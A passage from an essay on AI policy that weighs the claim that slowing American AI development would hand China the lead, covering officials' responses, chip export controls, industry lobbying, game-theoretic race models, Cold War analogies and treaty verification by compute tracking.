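Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more alarmed. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar program of data centers and power plants. But he too wanted a lead partly so that the United States could give up some of it to make AI safe. He soon launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Someone who believed the essay would have invested the same way, so the fund does not show that he was insincere,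 but it gives him a reason not to change his mind.

Anthropic would also gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. But in 2024 it concluded that the benefits of a California safety bill, SB 1047, probably outweighed the costs, and Amodei now wants pacing laws that would bind his own company. If Anthropic talked about China only to escape regulation, it would have little reason to take these positions.

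David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar," warned in June 2026 that overregulation could cause the United States to lose its AI lead over China, which he estimated at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

Some rules would shorten the American lead over China much more than others. Suppose the lead is seven and a half months. If a safety test delays every American release by one month, the lead falls to six and a half months and stays there. If a rule slows American progress by 10 percent while China keeps its speed, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year and lasts about six years. It might last longer, since Chinese labs that distill American models would probably slow down too. If American development stopped completely, the lead would be gone in seven and a half months. Each month of lead may matter more if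 AI is speeding up its own development. Even so, the race with China is a much weaker argument against a testing requirement than against a long pause by the United States alone.

### Withholding chips and selling them

People who agree that the United States must beat China can disagree about what winning means. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, important members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. If they were right, selling China advanced chips would be a serious mistake.

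Some of Trump's advisers reject the premise about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks says winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's," so he would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to develop its own chips. The chipmaker Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

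On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave both camps an argument by releasing R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model. Trump took office the same day and revoked Biden's executive order. The next day, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War."

David Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI executive order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." But the order mostly required companies to report to the government and did not stop them from training or releasing models, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that the order had held anyone back. Amodei instead argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that R1 made strong export controls on chips even more important.

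The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined several of these policies. Its first sentence describes the United States as racing for "global dominance" in AI. The administration proposed removing regulations, speeding up data center construction, discouraging state AI laws, and exporting American AI to allies. Transformer presents the plan mainly as a program of deregulation and exports, but the plan also recommended stricter enforcement of chip controls and more research on controlling AI systems.

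Officials have used the rivalry to justify public spending as well. *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) describes a House hearing in July at which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the Genesis Mission, a program of AI-driven research. More than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the program, and Republicans repeatedly called it essential to staying ahead of China. The two parties disagreed about science funding but shared the goal of leading. At another hearing in June, lawmakers from both parties had supported keeping the American lead, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*.

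In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the country needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He complained that Chinese firms distill closed American models. But Chinese companies can download open models too, so this policy would help the United States win users abroad more than it would keep technology from China.

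### Campaigns against AI laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for severe risks before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, funded a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI." The firm's cofounder Marc Andreessen had already written in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance.

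Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, without considering whether anyone would use them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. There is little evidence that the opponents' argument about China persuaded him.

OpenAI went further in its March 2025 recommendations for the AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. One proposal would loosen copyright restrictions on training data. American models might improve if companies could train on more text, but OpenAI was also fighting copyright lawsuits from newspapers and authors. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach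 the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Meta funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television ads in 2025 about the AI race. The group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China pull ahead. Meta also started two super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One focuses on AI policy in California and the other on candidates for state office elsewhere.

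In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a super PAC called Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." That November it chose Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill requiring large developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. The super PAC said such laws would help China win.

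In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group also favors export controls on chips, so both sides of the fight over regulation appeal to competition with China. Lobbying by companies that profit from the claim about a race with China is a reason to check that claim carefully, but it does not show that the claim is false.

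### How officials answered the call to slow down

Just before Amodei published his September essay, Bessent said at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Someone who believes this could reject a slowdown even if it would prevent accidents, because they would consider losing to China worse.

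President Trump responded to Amodei on September 13, during a trip to Ireland. When a journalist asked whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also blamed the warnings on "negative forces" bringing up "things that won't happen." So he argued both that slowing down would endanger the US lead and that the danger from AI was exaggerated. He didn't argue that rules would fail, and even said, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that."

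The next day Trump wrote on his social network that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies," according to Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*. That is nearly the opposite of saying nobody can control AI. Ayobami (2026), in *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI*, quotes Trump writing in the same post that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. This made opposition to AI sound disloyal, even when the opponents wanted China to slow down too.

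Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needs "some guardrails, some safety measures" but did not want to "lose our edge" over China, which he said would threaten national security. He proposed gathering industry leaders for one big meeting. Two days later he reportedly ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its competitive edge, and said that AI companies can regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites Reuters for these later remarks. Superville and Tang's earlier report confirms his worry about the edge but does not mention self-regulation. In both accounts, Johnson objects that slowing down would lose the United States its edge, but he does not deny that it would reduce the danger. His objection to a moratorium also assumes that China would not join one.

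Three other men said AI companies could stop or slow down voluntarily. According to Superville and Tang, David Sacks, now co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, wrote that AI leaders who did not want superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. Kratsios told Fox News on September 20 that companies that believe their technology is unsafe can simply stop and don't need anyone to force them, according to *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) that cites Business Insider. The next day, Bessent said of the labs, "They can slow down any time they want to," as Pringle reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026).

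In these replies, Kratsios and Bessent argued about who is responsible. They did not deny that slowing down would work, or say that stopping would cost too much. Telling a worried company to stop would be pointless if they believed another developer would immediately do the same work. Bessent accused the labs of wanting the government to be their "liability shield." But Amodei had asked the government to help coordinate safety standards and make them legally binding, which would give companies more duties.

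Their advice is also hard to reconcile with the race claim. If all the leading American labs took it, the United States would lose as much of its lead as it would under a law requiring the same slowdown. An official who thinks that losing to China would be a catastrophe should worry about either. Perhaps these officials did not expect the labs to stop, or did not believe that the labs were sincerely afraid. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving.

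Other politicians wanted more regulation. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, shared Trump's goal of staying ahead of China but denied that safety rules conflict with it. He said Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead," according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the top Democrat in the House, called for decisive action to slow AI development. Former vice president Kamala Harris wanted federal oversight and international agreements, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*.

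Trump continued to oppose new restrictions. On September 19 he said his administration would do nothing to stifle AI, while announcing an "AI Force" to coordinate responses to incidents in which AI gets out of control. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

The administration was nevertheless willing to negotiate with China about some risks. Kratsios said talks on avoiding shared dangers could be productive. In early October, Bessent said the United States would propose an emergency system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. He criticized the labs' warnings in the same interview, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without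 solutions is not leadership*.

By November the US and Chinese governments had set up a dialogue on what Bessent called "super intelligence." *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that they would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. Neither government committed to slowing AI development.

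## Does the race argument show that restraint would fail?

The race claim, that slowing down would hand China the lead and make things worse, depends on five premises:

1. China is trying to build the same kind of AI as the United States.
2. The country that builds it first will gain a decisive advantage.
3. If American developers slow down, they will lose the lead.
4. The two countries cannot agree to slow down together, or cannot verify that the other is keeping the agreement.
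5. Losing the lead would be worse than the added danger of going on at full speed.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 percent. But they are linked, because a China set on building superintelligence would be harder both to stay ahead of and to bargain with. Some versions of the claim also need fewer premises. For example, a person can oppose a purely American pause without showing that a treaty is impossible, or fear Chinese cyberattacks without believing that a Chinese lead would last forever.

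### What China wants from AI

Xi Jinping evidently thinks AI matters a great deal. In January 2026 he told ministers that it was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a whole-of-nation effort to develop Chinese technology, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says epoch-making technological transformation of AI can change the human* (2026). Some Chinese companies share their American rivals' goal of building AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that this is his company's aim. Also in January 2026, the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit on frontier AI in Beijing, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

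The Chinese government's AI Plus initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, set targets for how widely people use AI rather than for how capable it is. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) connects this push with the government's hope that higher productivity will offset a slowing economy. Zheng Yongnian, a public policy dean in Shenzhen, calls the American focus on AGI and frontier models an "elite route" and China's focus on applications a "mass route," according to *AI follows a ‘mass route’ with stronger application potential*.

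Chinese officials have even tried to restrain some AI investment. Days after the AI Plus plan came out, an official from the state planning agency promised to avoid "disorderly competition," and Xi had already cautioned local governments against investing too much in AI, as Fortune's *China warns against disorderly competition* (2025) reported. They worried about the kind of overcapacity that had pushed down electric vehicle prices. A government that expected superintelligence to determine which country would be most powerful this century would probably worry less about building too many data centers.

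Still, a government that wants AI in every factory has good reasons to want the best models too, and a secret project would not appear in a published plan. Chinese leaders could change their priorities if they came to believe the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. The premise that China seeks the same goal is true of several Chinese companies, but the evidence that the Chinese state wants to use AI everywhere is much stronger than the evidence that it is racing to superintelligence.

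### How far ahead the United States is

On December 3, 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had found a six-to-seven-month gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity. The gap therefore depends on which ability one measures. Both comparisons leave out models that labs have built but not released.

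Chinese executives at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu have described a larger gap, warning in January that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, which makes their pessimism weaker evidence.

Their complaint about chips is well founded, though. Egypt Independent quotes Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, as saying that American companies were putting massive computing power into next-generation research while Chinese labs were stretched thin. It also reports that US export controls keep Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips out of China, and that Chinese chipmakers can't produce enough of their own. In November 2026 Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028. An analyst at Counterpoint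 Research blamed the chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The Chinese labs have found ways around part of the shortage, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which still describes it as a real constraint.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

A three-month lead could matter much more than it sounds if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose the American labs start making progress five times as fast, and the Chinese labs do the same three months later. In those three months, the American labs make as much progress as they used to make in 15. Their lead in capability has grown fivefold, even though the Chinese labs are still three months behind on the calendar.

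For the lead to be decisive, the leader would also have to use it before the rival speeds up in turn, for instance by disabling the rival's data centers or weapons. That would be an act of war, and nobody knows whether it would work. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but it did not stop the Soviet program or gain lasting control over Soviet policy. AI might differ from the bomb because it could attack through computer networks with little warning. But Chinese developers can also copy American models much more easily than Soviet engineers could copy a bomb.

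So the premise depends on a fast acceleration and on a government prepared to exploit it. A smaller advantage, such as better cyberweapons for a few months, is much more likely. That advantage gives the United States a reason to want a lead, but it's too weak to justify keeping one no matter how great the danger.

### What a slowdown would cost

A rival that learns from the leader may slow down when the leader does. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and its developers cut their pace by half. If Chinese progress were fully independent, China would catch up in six months. If half of China's progress came from copying American methods and outputs, Chinese developers would slow to three-quarters of their former pace and need a year to catch up. The share attributed to copying is invented for this example, and copying is hard to measure. But the three-month gap partly reflects how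 quickly Chinese labs can follow, and they may follow faster than they could advance on their own.

Chip controls lengthen this period. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under license, that Chinese companies had ordered few, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own. He was defending the administration's policy, but the delays at Tencent are consistent with what he said. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports new restrictions on foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese firms.

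The United States would therefore lose its lead if it halted alone for a long time, but probably not if it delayed by a few weeks. Chip controls give it time to slow down, but they also make Chinese officials less inclined to believe that an American proposal to slow down is about safety.

### What the two governments have agreed

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In Washington in September, they went a little further and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. According to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to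 call the technology "super intelligence," but the Chinese announcement calls it AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails at the September meeting, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

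The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This covers more than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has published a way to check the new agreement. The dialogue may have stalled. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold the expected follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to a *South China Morning Post* report of December 3.

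That report was mainly about a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, where senior Chinese advisers rejected the calls by Amodei and Altman for a slower pace. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a national laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes the remarks.

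China's Foreign Ministry had been harsher in September, when it dismissed the proposals as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Chinese experts whom Qi quoted that month thought that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China. Amodei's plan to slow down only as far as the American lead allows, while withholding chips, can look to a Chinese official like a way of staying ahead, just as a Chinese proposal to slow down would look suspicious in Washington if China were leading.

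All this is strong evidence that Beijing will not soon join a general slowdown on American terms, but weaker evidence against narrower agreements. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, and these are among the systems Amodei most wants to control. Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting and urged the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. These men advise the government and do not speak for it, but their remarks show that some of its advisers worry about controlling AI.

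### Two games

Whether restraint can work also depends on what each country expects of the other. Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side likes joint restraint best but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do the same. If the chance that the rival restrains itself is *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better if *p* is above one half.

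At *p* = 0.6, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6. If an adviser persuades the president that China is less cooperative than he thought, and *p* falls to 0.4, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so the president should race. The danger is the same, and he values each outcome as before. Only his second-order belief, meaning his belief about what others believe or want, has changed.

If Chinese leaders see the United States racing and conclude that they must race too, the adviser's warning comes true and both countries get 2 instead of 4. But China might have raced anyway, in which case heeding the warning got the United States 2 instead of 1. A race that follows such a warning is therefore poor evidence either that the warning was correct or that it caused the race.

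If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is always one more than restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Persuading the president that China will hold back doesn't change what he should do, because a restrained rival is easier to beat.

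Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on whether a country would rather win alone or be safe together, and that depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Suppose that racing alone is worth 6 if the resulting AI stays under control and 0 if it doesn't, and that the other values stay fixed. With a one in two chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 3, as in the assurance game. With a one in six chance, it is worth 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one to the other at a one in three chance. Someone who takes the danger of AI seriously but treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma must also think that winning alone is worth a great deal, or that the danger is only moderate.

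The two countries may also see different games. Trump has said that the scenarios critics describe won't happen, and Gao says that development is paramount. If they mean it, they may prefer a joint race to a joint slowdown, and neither game would describe their situation. Better assurances about the rival would not help, because the obstacle would be their estimate of the danger. On narrower matters, such as keeping humans in charge of military decisions, both governments say they prefer joint restraint. The same two countries can therefore be in an assurance game over one measure and have no wish to cooperate on another.

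### A model of cutting corners

In these games a country either races or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how careful competitors would be while racing. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

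If a team wins without a disaster, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the next team by *d*, and that the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can win by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, for a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It will let the leader win as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*, which is true when *s* is no higher than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

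With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60 percent, and at 0.2 it is zero. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the lead is then likely to be smaller.

Knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have full enmity and their capabilities could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to 67 percent on average, because a leader who knows that the race is close chooses a lower safety level.

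This model supports part of the race claim, since a larger lead allows more safety, as Anthropic argues in its paper on competition with China. It also shows a danger in making the claim, because persuading two rivals that losing would be a catastrophe raises *e* and makes both less careful. The model leaves out treaties, inspections and any safety work that makes a product better instead of slower. Its percentages are useful for comparing cases, but they don't predict the risk of a real race.

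### Warnings about race rhetoric

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed. It could crowd out careful thought about how to make AI safe and beneficial, and provoke other countries into racing. An actual race would push developers to cut corners and could lead to conflict between states. A victory might concentrate power in very few hands. They recommended talking about AI as a shared project instead, and asked researchers to help.

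Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), after the idea of a race to superintelligence had become common in Washington. He argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing such a race, and that Americans who insisted it was could bring one about. Meanwhile, AI companies had used the idea in their campaigns against regulation.

One objection is that competition exists whatever people call it. Both governments would notice China's 2017 plan and the American chip controls even if nobody used the word "race." Chinese advisers also give domestic reasons for refusing to slow down, such as economic development, and they did not get these reasons from American speakers.

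Both papers describe a plausible mechanism, which the assurance game makes precise, but neither measures the effect of rhetoric, such as how much a speech in Washington changes spending in Beijing. The evidence on China's aims has also become more mixed since 2025. Xi now speaks of a whole-of-nation effort, and Asia Society mentions reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models, which suggests it may see them as strategic assets.

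A government also needs accurate warnings about its rivals. If a Chinese lab were about to overtake the American ones, a rule against saying so would leave the United States unprepared. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does support demanding evidence before anyone announces a race, since a false alarm can do so much harm.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans have raced before against a rival that was not actually ahead. In 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Their fear helped start the Manhattan Project. But by 1942 German officials had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and their scientists continued with a much smaller program.

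In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg, and the Allies learned how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December because he had concluded that the original reason for the work was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

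The project's secrecy also helped convince the Soviet Union to compete. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing about fission, guessed the reason, and urged Stalin to start a program. Soviet spies supplied better evidence. By then Germany, the rival the Americans feared, had mostly dropped out.

The original fear of a Nazi bomb was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and such a bomb would have been a disaster. The better lesson is that people kept working on the Manhattan Project after the fear proved wrong. By then the project had its own momentum, new purposes and a staff who wanted it to succeed.

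The belief in a missile gap in the late 1950s began with weaker evidence. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the gap. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, though the actual number was probably four.

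The Kennedy administration knew that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet inferiority. If so, the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead contributed to a real American lead, and then to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

Two cases can't show that races usually rest on mistakes, and rivals do sometimes cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it made biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them. Today's evidence about China is also better than the evidence about Soviet missiles was in 1958. Anyone can download a Chinese model and test it, so an imaginary lead in released models would soon be exposed. But testing public models can't rule out a secret government project, so claims about one could still rest on the kind of guesswork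 that produced the missile gap.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

Satellites corrected the mistake about missiles because missiles and their launch sites are large. Code is easy to hide, but the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialized chips, housed in data centers that use as much electricity as a city.

Imperfect verification can be enough to deter cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 5 and joint restraint was worth 4. If the rival catches the cheating early, it races too, and the cheater gets only 2. If the chance of early detection is *q*, cheating on a restrained rival is worth 5 − 3*q* on average, which is less than 4 when *q* is above one-third. Inspections that meet this threshold turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But if a few months of cheating could win a decisive advantage, inspectors would have to catch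 it much sooner.

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has three parts:

1. Countries keep track of who owns advanced AI chips, starting at the few factories that make them.
2. The chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, and the developer keeps a log of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips, compare their records with the developer's log, and repeat small parts of the training to see whether they get the same result.

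To hide a forbidden training run, a developer would have to falsify the log so that it still produced the recorded model. Shavit expected this to be very difficult. Governments could also use satellite images, electricity data, staff interviews and whistleblower protections. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that rely on people. They conclude that states could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that important technical problems remain.

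How well a treaty limiting AI training works depends on how many chips stay hidden from inspectors. An H200 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. If the treaty forbade runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, a country that hid 1,000 H200s would need about 79 years to complete a forbidden run, and one that hid 10,000 would need about eight. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small sites without much harm.

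Epoch AI estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. If that continues, the same result will take one twenty-seventh of the operations after three years, and the 10,000 hidden chips could produce it in three and a half months. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

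Experts have other doubts about verification. Companies already own millions of chips that keep no tamper-proof records, and smugglers have moved some to places where no government has counted them. As China makes more of its own chips, counts at Western factories will miss more of the total. Developers also improve models by having them practice tasks and do research, which can look from outside like ordinary use by customers. Inspectors who get close enough to tell the difference may see military secrets or model weights worth billions of dollars.

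These problems make a treaty with strict limits on all frontier research hard to verify today. Simpler promises are much easier to verify. Each government can check, without inspecting any chips, whether the other has reported a publicly known incident, and a ban on the very largest training runs would be easier to check than a limit on using AI to improve AI. The premise that no agreement could be reached or verified is stronger for the slowdown that Amodei's critics most want than for the modest agreements that the two governments have started to discuss.

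### Whether losing would be worse

Suppose that slowing down lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of losing the lead by 20 points. Slowing down is worthwhile if losing the lead is less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, many people would say losing the lead is less than a quarter as bad.

The risk of a catastrophe may also depend on who leads. If a Chinese lead would itself add 10 points of risk, the extra 20 percent chance of it adds 2 points, so slowing down reduces the total risk by only 3 points. A slowdown is then worthwhile only if losing the lead, apart from the added risk, is less than 15 percent as bad as extinction.

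It is hard to say whether Chinese developers would be more reckless. Anthropic's evidence about their safety testing suggests that they would be. But Chinese firms must follow more regulations than foreign competitors, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Much of this regulation protects the Communist Party's hold on power, and a chatbot that never criticizes the party may still be dangerous. China also has no comprehensive AI law, although the government said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

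The other uncertainty is how long the harm would last. The United States could recover from a Chinese lead of a few months in 2027. A permanent global dictatorship might be almost as bad as extinction, and some people would consider it worse. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins makes sense only if he means something like that dictatorship, which would require China's lead to be decisive as well as real. By contrast, Chen (2026) argues in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that winning the race would not protect the winner from the risks of AI. That is true, and it would be equally true if China won.

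## What people do when an outcome seems settled or others will not act

The three claims about AI matter politically only if hearing them changes what people believe or do. Psychologists have studied how people respond when an outcome seems settled, and political scientists have studied whether voters stop supporting climate policy when other countries do little. Neither group has found that people usually give up.

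### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

In the week before the US presidential election of November 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco's airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). Each questionnaire gave a forecast from analysts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections almost exactly. Some forecasts had Al Gore winning by eight points, some had George W. Bush winning by eight, and the rest had a closer result. Participants then rated how desirable they would find each man's presidency on a scale from 1 to 9.

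Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher when each seemed likelier to win. Democrats rated Gore lower when he seemed likelier to lose, and their tendency to rate Bush higher when he seemed likelier to win fell just short of statistical significance. People who belonged to neither party did not change their ratings. Psychologists call these shifts rationalization. People think less of an outcome they want as it becomes less likely (sour grapes) and think better of one they don't want as it becomes more likely (sweet lemons).

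The forecast had a modest effect. It explained about 4 percent of the differences in ratings of Bush that other factors left unexplained, while party explained about 42 percent. These percentages are calculated from the paper's test statistics. A discouraging forecast softened partisans' opinions but did not come close to reversing them.

The election forecast also told participants how other people would vote, and they may just have been following the crowd. So in a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees put the chance of a tuition change at 20, 50 or 80 percent. Students found a very large increase less undesirable when it was more likely, and a very large decrease less attractive when it was less likely. The odds did not affect their opinion of very small changes. People apparently rationalize only outcomes they care about, which would also explain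 why nonpartisans ignored the forecast.

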